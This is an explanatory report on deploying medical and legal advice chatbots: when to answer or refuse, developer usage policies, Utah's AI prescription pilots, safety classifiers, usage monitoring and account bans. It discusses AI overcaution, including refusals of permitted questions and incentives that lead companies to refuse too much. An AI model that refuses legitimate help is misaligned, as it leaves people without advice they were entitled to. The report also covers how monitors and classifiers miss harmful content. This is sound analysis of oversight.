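| "I take lisinopril. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" | Unclear: general information or individual advice |
| "My potassium result is 5.9. Is that bad?" | Unclear: explanation or individual advice |
| "I've run out of acne cream. Send the pharmacy a new prescription." | Acting for the user |
| "How long does a landlord in Ohio have to return a deposit?" | General information |
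| "What does clause 14 of my lease mean?" | Unclear: explanation or individual advice |
| "My landlord kept my deposit. Should I sue?" | Individual advice |
| "Write my claim for the deposit and file it." | Acting for the user |

A drug leaflet gives everyone the same warning about ibuprofen, but this user may act on the chatbot's answer tonight. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is among the more detailed, but it doesn't settle the other two unclear cases either. It counts interpreting someone's test results to reach a diagnosis as medical advice, but not explaining a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. Whether the potassium question counts as medical advice could therefore depend on whether a doctor has commented on the result, which the chatbot may not know. The policy also allows a chatbot to explain what a law says without applying it to the user's circumstances. But a lease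 is part of those circumstances, so it is hard to explain clause 14 without telling the user what she owes.

People can also turn most requests for advice into general questions. If a chatbot won't tell a tenant whether to sue, she can ask when a tenant in Ohio would normally win such a claim. She gets much the same facts and uses them the same way. A deployer that answers only the general question mostly helps people who know how to rephrase their requests, and they probably need the least help. The line between information and advice matters for legal risk, but it is a poor guide to which answers are safe.

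### Comparing an answer with a refusal

A better method is to consider how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how likely the model is to make it, whether the user could catch it in time, and what the user would do if the chatbot refused. Utah runs supervised trials of medical AI but, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. This rule is sensible, but it leaves out what happens to people who get no answer.

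Take the question about ibuprofen. Combined with lisinopril, it can injure the kidneys, especially in people who already have kidney disease or also take a diuretic (a "water tablet"). Suppose 100,000 people ask, and 10,000 of them are at high risk for one of these reasons. If the people whom the chatbot correctly warns avoid ibuprofen, the number of lasting injuries in the high-risk group is

n × e × (1 − c) × h × (1 − u)

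where n is the 10,000 people at high risk, e is the chance that the answer wrongly reassures them, and c is the chance that they check with a pharmacist and learn of the error. The chance that the combination injures them is h, and u is the chance that they recover fully. For a refusal, replace e × (1 − c) with a, the share who take ibuprofen anyway.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose h is 2%, u is two-thirds, and one person in ten checks. A chatbot that answers immediately wrongly reassures 30% of the high-risk group. One that first asks about kidney disease and other medicines wrongly reassures 5%. If the chatbot refuses to answer, 60% take the tablets anyway because they have some in the cupboard.

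| Response | High-risk users who take ibuprofen | Kidney injuries | Lasting injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 6,000 | 120 | 40 |
| Answer immediately | 2,700 | 54 | 18 |
| Ask two questions, then answer | 450 | 9 | 3 |

The severity of the injury doesn't affect which response is safest here, because the same injury can follow from an answer or a refusal. Answering is safer than refusing only if e × (1 − c) is less than a, the share of refused users who would take ibuprofen anyway. That share must exceed 27% for the immediate answer to be safer, and 4.5% with the two questions. A deployer could estimate a by asking a sample of the users it refuses what they did next.

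Severity matters more in deciding how much further checking to do. Having a pharmacist spend two minutes on each of the 100,000 questions would take about 3,300 hours and prevent at most nine injuries. That time would be much easier to justify if the mistake were usually fatal.

Severity also matters when the answer leads people to do something dangerous. A day-by-day schedule for stopping an epilepsy medicine, like the one ChatGPT allegedly gave Bowen Wan, may lead someone to try stopping when she would have been afraid to do it without help. Here *a* is low and an error can be fatal, so the chatbot should withhold the schedule but still help with the side effect that bothers her.

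### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

A deployer that rents its model must also follow the developer's terms. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which cover businesses that connect their software to Google's models.

| Developer | Medical advice in a customer's product | Legal advice in a customer's product |
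|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" if the advice requires a licence | The same |
| Anthropic | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" it first, and the recipient must know that AI helped | The same |
| Google (Gemini API) | Prohibited | No specific ban, but a warning not to rely on it |

Anthropic's rule is stricter than OpenAI's because someone must review each recommendation. Under OpenAI's rule, a lawyer who approved a product's design but never sees its answers might count as "appropriate involvement". Google's medical rule has no exception for review, so a clinic whose doctors check every message would apparently still break it. The clinic might be able to use Google Cloud instead, which has separate terms.

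Google is much less strict in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers many of its own products and doesn't ban advice. The policy prohibits deceptive claims of expertise and unsupervised automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare and law. OpenAI likewise requires human review when its customers automate high-stakes medical or legal actions, including submissions, so a service that files court claims without that review would probably break the rule.

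These policies are contracts with customers, so they don't stop a developer's own chatbot from answering. If a start-up builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model that gives tenants individual legal advice, the start-up must involve a lawyer. But a tenant can ask ChatGPT about her own deposit and get an answer without a lawyer's involvement. OpenAI's current wording allows this because it restricts tools that advise "others", and the tenant isn't offering anyone a tool. Anthropic's rule seems to work similarly, since it applies to people who use its models to provide a recommendation.

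OpenAI's 2025 wording was broader, barring the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a professional was involved. The law firm Baker Donelson explained in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask ChatGPT for legal and medical advice, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also describes such clauses as a way to shift liability to users.

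The double standard can reasonably be defended because OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT and correct recurring problems, but may not know how a small firm presents its answers or whether anyone tests them. However, this makes the tenant safer only if OpenAI actually does the monitoring. A deployer shouldn't assume that it may offer whatever ChatGPT offers, or that an answer is safe because the contract allows it.

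### Disclaimers and other forms of answer

A deployer that decides to respond can use one form of answer or combine several. A refusal works best when it covers only the dangerous part of a request and includes what the person should do now. Refusing everything has its own risks, since doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases in Wu's NOHARM test.

Disclaimers have become rare in AI models' medical answers, though they are easy to add. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023,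 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The decline is clear, but the yearly figures depend on very few models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers and seems to account for most of the 2024 average. The paper also reports a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but the 1.05% is hard to reconcile with its own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. That alone should put the 2025 average at about 10%.

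The study also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so it doesn't show that models stopped referring people to doctors. The researchers accessed the models through the developer interface, and a consumer website might add its own notice.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Their study measured how often disclaimers appeared but not whether they changed what users did, so it can't show that restoring them would prevent harm. A fixed notice under every answer also can't help a user tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. Oddly, across all years, the models included disclaimers in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions. A deployer could test its own notice by showing it to a random half of users who ask about medicines, then asking both halves whether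 they checked with a pharmacist.

A user's replies to follow-up questions can change the correct answer. But as Hua's test showed, a general instruction to ask questions first may not uncover the decisive fact, so specifying the essential questions for common topics is probably safer. For ibuprofen, the assistant should ask about kidney disease and other medicines, while its questions about a lawsuit should include which court issued the papers and when they arrived. Some people will leave before replying, so the first message should include a safe temporary instruction, such as not to take the tablet yet.

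If the message already describes an emergency, the chatbot should tell the person where to go, how soon and why before asking anything else. "Go to the emergency department now, because a sudden severe headache can mean bleeding in the brain" is more useful than "seek medical attention if you are concerned". The deployer also has to check that ordinary details don't stop the referral, as normal blood test results apparently did with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner.

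Cited sources help most when the user can check them quickly. The deadline on the tenant's court papers, or the clerk's telephone number, may help her more than three court decisions, because she may not be able to tell whether the decisions support the answer, and models still invent some of the decisions they cite. In the ibuprofen example, a link to the right page of the drug leaflet would raise c, the chance that the user catches a mistake.

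Professional review can catch errors the user would miss, but having a person read every answer is slow and expensive. A deployer may therefore want to start with full review and reduce it as evidence builds up.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying this with a system that acts for its users. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new acne prescriptions. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

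The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, not tablets. It must block or refer cases that involve severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding. Human review then loosens in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
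| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a handover to a physician | Rest of the pilot |

Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state to move to the next stage. Because the stages have minimum lengths, Stage 3 can't begin before December 28. After a severe adverse event, physicians must go back to reviewing everything.

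Meeting these conditions is fairly weak evidence of safety on its own. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may also agree too readily. With no serious adverse events among 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%. A 3% rate would be unacceptable for a blood thinner, but Nolla's treatments are very unlikely to cause serious harm, and this choice of drugs probably protects patients more than the 95% target does.

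Reviewing a sample of prescriptions misses most rare errors. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and two contain a serious mistake. A 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every side effect will catch some of the mistakes the sample misses, but not one where the AI mistakes a more serious skin condition for acne.

The campaign group Public Citizen objected to this kind of design before Nolla's pilot began, warning in its May 2026 *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state's medical licensing board had already asked officials in a letter to suspend an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed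 its letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Early results from the Doctronic pilot were mildly encouraging. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now applies that threshold to each group of medicines separately. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of common blood pressure tablets are little evidence of how well the AI handles a drug for heart rhythm. A deployer that loosens review of legal answers should likewise count evictions and immigration cases separately.

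The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its user terms for medical harm caused by the AI's outputs. A licensed physician is the official prescriber for each order. Patients can therefore hold someone responsible even when no physician saw the prescription before it went out.

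### How much to refuse

The case for broad refusal is that people ask for advice because they can't judge the answer. Bean's trial found no benefit from chatbots over ordinary searching, so it isn't obvious that people lose much when a chatbot refuses. A chatbot can also repeat one dangerous mistake to thousands of people before anyone notices. Refusal is easier to test than good advice, and it may send some people to a professional who can examine them or read the whole contract.

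But many people have no professional to go to. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, cites a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says dermatologists who see fewer ordinary acne cases would have more time for melanoma. Fadul has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. Many tenants facing eviction can't afford a lawyer. If a chatbot gives them only general rules, they still have to apply those rules to their own case, which is usually the hard part.

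The harm from refusing is also much harder to see. A user who follows a bad answer has a transcript to show a court, but people who miss a deadline after a refusal may never think to blame the chatbot. A company worried about lawsuits will therefore tend to refuse too much. One that earns money from long conversations has an incentive to answer too much, so its own judgment of the right balance isn't very reliable unless it follows up with the people it refuses.

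It seems right for a general chatbot to give explanations and ordinary individual advice freely, as long as it asks for the essential facts. It makes more sense to refuse help with dangerous plans that people would be unlikely to attempt without it, and with prescriptions or court filings that no professional has approved. How much a chatbot should refuse also depends on who runs it. If a hospital's nurses reply within the hour, its chatbot can refuse many more questions than a free app can, because the patients it turns away will soon get an answer.

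## Finding and stopping prohibited use in a running service

Rules about what a service may answer do little good unless the deployer checks whether its model and users follow them. A large service handles too many messages for people to read, so companies use classifiers to sort them. A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. Checking the request works well when the request alone shows the harm, as when someone uploads a photograph and asks for a fake nude. For medical questions, checking the answer is usually more important, because the same question about stopping a medicine can lead to a careful reply or a dangerous schedule for stopping it.

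### How a classifier learns the rules

*Llama Guard* (2023) trained a language model to identify prohibited conversations, an approach that is now common. According to *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), the model receives a numbered list of prohibited categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the answers, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. Like a deepfake detector, it learns from labelled examples, but people often disagree about which conversations are prohibited. For a safety test from the industry association MLCommons, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) used three raters per example and took the majority view.

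Llama Guard 2, which Meta released in 2024, begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe". Meta uses the probability of "unsafe" as a score, with a threshold of 0.5. It trained the classifier on difficult examples in which another model had rewritten the policy so that the correct label flipped. To label these correctly, the classifier has to take account of the policy and can't rely only on particular words in the text.

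### What "specialized advice" means

Llama Guard 2's "specialized advice" category covers answers that contain specialised financial, medical or legal advice, or that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. Read literally, that definition includes most useful answers to the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril.

The category of the same name in AILuminate is narrower because it allows medical, legal, financial and election advice if the answer includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Raters must ignore whether the advice is correct. A 25-day schedule for stopping an epilepsy medicine could therefore pass if it ended by suggesting a visit to the doctor, while correct advice to take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen could fail for lack of a disclaimer. The rule simplifies the raters' work, but a deployer who adopts it will mostly be measuring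 whether answers include disclaimers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice.

A deployer can write its own categories instead. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a classifier that has an "Unauthorized Advice" category but also accepts a custom policy, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to change Llama Guard's category descriptions. Categories such as "gives doses or dates for stopping a prescribed medicine without the prescriber's approval" and "claims to hold a professional licence" would be much more useful than "medical advice".

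### How well classifiers recognise prohibited advice

The table shows results from three sources. Meta tested Llama Guard 2 on its own data, and NVIDIA hosts a page with results for the newer Llama Guard 4. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail against rules drawn from documents from bar associations and a court organisation.

| Classifier | What it had to recognise | Prohibited items caught | Harmless items flagged |
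|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Answers with specialised advice | 80.8% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Unsafe answers, average of 13 categories | 69% | 11% |
| Bedrock Guardrail | Requests that break rules from the Texas Bar | 44.1% | 11.8% |
| Bedrock Guardrail | Requests that break rules from the D.C. Bar | 22.0% | 3.8% |

The table can't be used to rank the products, because each test used different material and a different definition of what is prohibited. The results suggest that a classifier performs best on the policy it was trained for. A deployer with unusual rules should expect results closer to the bottom half of the table until it has tested the classifier on its own conversations.

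*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well moderation tools detect harmful requests phrased in professional jargon. On an F1 scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI's general moderation tool scored 1.0 for medical requests and 0.7 for legal ones. WildGuard, a classifier built on a language model, scored 81.0 and 88.0, and the researchers' own classifier scored 91.2 and 94.6. However, GPT-4o wrote the harmful specialist requests and three other AI models labelled them. Specialists checked the financial part of the dataset but not the medical or legal parts. Some trial lawyers might dispute the label on one of the paper's examples of a harmful request, which asks how to question potential jurors so as to exclude people with diverse viewpoints. The study is good evidence that general moderation tools miss harmful requests phrased in jargon, but it provides little evidence about ordinary patients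 and tenants who want advice.

Classifiers also block harmless questions. *PGuard* (2026) reports that classifiers wrongly flagged about 6% to 22% of harmless requests on tests designed to provoke this mistake. Versions of the paper's own classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary harmless text requests.

One reason for these errors is that a conversation's topic is much easier to recognise than its purpose. A pensioner who pastes in a threatening letter from a supposed law firm uses much the same words as the swindler who wrote it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. A classifier that flagged every conversation about scams could therefore flag up to three potential victims for each swindler.

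Individual advice is also hard to recognise because a question such as "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" may come from a patient or a pharmacy student, and the only evidence of which may be in an earlier message. The classifier should therefore process the whole conversation, though this costs more and exposes more private information to the system.

### Estimating how common a prohibited use is

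The number of flags doesn't show how common a prohibited use is, because it includes false alarms and leaves out everything the classifier missed. A random sample is better. Suppose reviewers read n = 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 30 prohibited ones. The estimated share, p, is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 1.0% to 2.0%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would mean 100,000 to 200,000 prohibited ones.

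The interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly marked one in 200 harmless conversations as prohibited, about ten of the 30 they marked would be errors. A second reviewer should therefore check all 30, which takes little time, and a sample of the rest.

A simple random sample also works badly for rare uses. If a use occurs in one of 10,000 conversations, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing no examples. The deployer can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose a classifier flags 40,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged ones and find prohibited use in 300, then read 1,000 of the others and find it in three. The estimated total is 12,000 flagged plus 2,880 unflagged, or 14,880 conversations, again about 1.5%.

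This method also gives an estimate that the classifier catches about 81% of prohibited conversations, but that estimate depends heavily on the three missed conversations that reviewers found. With so few cases, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 600 to 8,400, so the classifier might catch as little as 59%. To narrow this range, reviewers would have to read many more unflagged conversations, most of which would contain no prohibited use.

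### When there are too many flags to read

*PGuard* found a false positive rate of roughly 4% for ordinary requests. At that rate, five million harmless requests a day would produce 200,000 flags. If a reviewer handles 300 a day, the deployer needs about 667 reviewers at work every day, or a staff of more than 930 if each works five days a week. Each flag would get 96 seconds in an eight-hour shift, which is too short to judge a message history as long as Bowen Wan's.

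The deployer has to rank flags by how much harm could follow and how soon. A human reviewer should quickly see a plan to stop an essential medicine or a script for a fake kidnapping. The service can respond automatically to a flagged but routine legal question, with a safer answer or a request for missing facts. Reviewers should still read a random sample of the low-ranked flags, because a classifier trained on old kinds of harm may underrate a new one.

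### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its chatbot without having staff read raw conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still include private information.

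Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. At that price, five million would cost around $2,400, far less than a day's pay for 667 reviewers. On nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics were known, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later described an attack that extracts private information from summaries like Clio's. A deployer should therefore restrict access to the summaries even if they look anonymous.

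In a million conversations with the consumer version of Claude, the largest subject was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Writing, research and education each accounted for 6% to 10%. These shares date from 2024 and describe one general chatbot, so a deployer needs to measure its own share of health and legal questions. That share would not measure prohibited use, because most people who ask about a medicine or a lease are using the service as allowed.

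When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it keeps the small groups of conversations, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation. A deployer might find an impersonation ring in the same way, for example if dozens of accounts ask for translations of nearly identical pleas for bail money.

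Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what a user intends and isn't useful for finding rare events, however serious. A woman who planned to stop her epilepsy medicine would probably go unnoticed in a large group of conversations about side effects. To find her, the deployer needs a check that follows a single account over time and flags it when, for example, a user who planned to reduce a dose later reports a seizure.

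### Investigating accounts

Fraudsters' individual requests can look harmless too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as at least six invented law firms, as real lawyers and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It targeted people who had already lost money to fraud, promised to recover the money and demanded fees, including a 15% "service fee". The group had ChatGPT make fake bar association membership cards, which a classifier might well recognise. But its most common request was to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes in the style of a lawyer, and a classifier would find almost nothing to flag in a polite letter about recovering a debt.

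An investigation may start with a classifier's flag, a suspicious group of conversations or a tip from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Investigators can then look for related accounts, which may share unusual wording, payment details, internet connections or working hours. If they ban only the first account they find, the operator will probably keep using the others. In the WhatsApp case, OpenAI banned a whole network of accounts and passed identifying details to other companies and the authorities.

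Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to chat with users as thousands of invented people. The software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared details of the apps with Apple and Google, and alerted other AI companies whose models the network had used for other tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports that offenders increasingly combine several models, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of the operation.

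Like lists of incidents, these reports are better for learning warning signs than for measuring abuse. Anthropic says its examples are not typical. Estimates of losses come largely from what the fraudsters wrote to the chatbot, and OpenAI says it could not verify them. Bans have limited effect on a determined operator. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

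### Choosing a response

A deployer needs several responses, because banning everyone who triggers a classifier would be absurd and a warning won't stop a criminal group.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or safer answer | A single request that may be innocent | A user asks for a politician's voice |
| Restricted feature | Repeated or more serious signs | The user can't clone new voices without proving consent |
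| Suspension | Strong signs, while staff investigate | Several linked accounts send the same plea for bail money |
| Ban | Reviewed evidence of deliberate misuse | An account forges lawyers' membership cards |
| Report to the police | A legal duty to report, or someone in immediate danger | An identifiable person is about to pay a fake kidnapper |

How sure the deployer needs to be that a user is committing fraud depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that banning an innocent user does as much harm as leaving a fraudster alone. A ban then does more good than harm only if the chance of fraud exceeds 50%. If restricting voice cloning prevents 80% of the fraudster's harm and does an innocent user a tenth as much harm as a ban, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. The deployer can therefore restrict the feature on fairly weak evidence and save bans for cases that someone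 has reviewed.

Bans make much less sense for people who ask for advice. A tenant who asks a prohibited question about her eviction needs a better answer, and closing her account would leave her with less help before the hearing. Bans are more appropriate for a business customer that has built a "Dr Maya, MD" chatbot on a rented model and ignores the developer's terms. They also make sense for a user who uses medical language against someone else, as in the alleged case of the stalker who circulated false clinical reports.

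A service should also tell users when it has restricted them. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Telling users matters at least as much for medical advice, because someone who is secretly given a vaguer answer may conclude that her symptoms are unimportant.

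Some reports to the authorities are routine. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Most of them (12,614) came from matching files against the hashes of known abuse images, which is far more certain than guessing a user's intention from a conversation. For other suspected crimes, a trained employee should read the evidence before anyone calls the police, because the user may be a novelist writing fiction, and someone could be seriously hurt if armed police went to their home.

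### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It had banned 690,000 in the same period a year earlier, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The 2026 total also covers breaches of the company's terms and regional restrictions, so the increase doesn't mean that harmful use grew more than sixteenfold. Part of the increase probably came from the networks of fraudulent accounts that rival companies used to copy Claude.

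Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 10.6% of the appeals. In the previous six months, the share was about 3.3%, according to No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces the company's figures. The number of wrongful bans is much harder to estimate. It would be 42,000 if every wrongly banned person had appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if 10.6% of all bans were mistakes. The true number is probably between these, because innocent people are more likely to appeal, but some give up or never try. A company could get a much better estimate by having staff review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

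*No AI Lockout* objects that ordinary users can often only submit a form and then get no reply. A fair appeals process would tell the user which rule the company thinks they broke, use a reviewer who had no part in the ban, and set a deadline for the decision. Detailed reasons could help fraudsters, so the company may have to withhold exactly how it detected the suspected violation. It should also consider what the user loses during the appeal. Someone who speaks through a synthetic copy of her own voice should be able to keep using it, even if the service stops her from creating new copies.

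### After an incident or a model update

When something goes wrong, the deployer should record what the service produced, which model version was running, when the first warning sign appeared and how long the response took. If it rents the model, it should also send the example to the developer, who may be able to correct the problem for other customers. In a fraud case, the deployer may also need to alert the bank or platform the fraudster is using.

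The deployer should turn each incident into a new test case and rerun the tests after updates, including updates to the classifier. Even a better model can phrase dangerous advice in a way that the old classifier doesn't recognise. Some cases should stay private. MLCommons, for example, keeps its official test questions secret and holds others in reserve.

Fresh samples of real conversations can show whether an update has raised the rate of prohibited answers, but only if the samples are large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.5% to 3%, the deployer needs about 1,530 conversations from before the update and as many from after it. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1.5% to 2%, it would need about 10,800 of each. For smaller changes, the deployer has to rely on its written tests and on complaints.

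### How much to monitor

This monitoring has a drawback even if nobody is banned. People tell chatbots about their diagnoses, debts and lawsuits, and someone who expects a stranger to read her question may not ask it. But a company that never examines conversations like Bowen Wan's cannot step in.

The most reasonable compromise seems to be to check every conversation automatically and have people read only those with serious flags and small random samples. The deployer should log each time an employee opens a conversation and forbid any use of these checks for advertising. Some customers may need stronger privacy. Anthropic excluded trusted organisations from its safety analysis with Clio if it had agreed not to retain their data. A similar exclusion could suit a hospital, but it would then have to look for dangerous answers itself.
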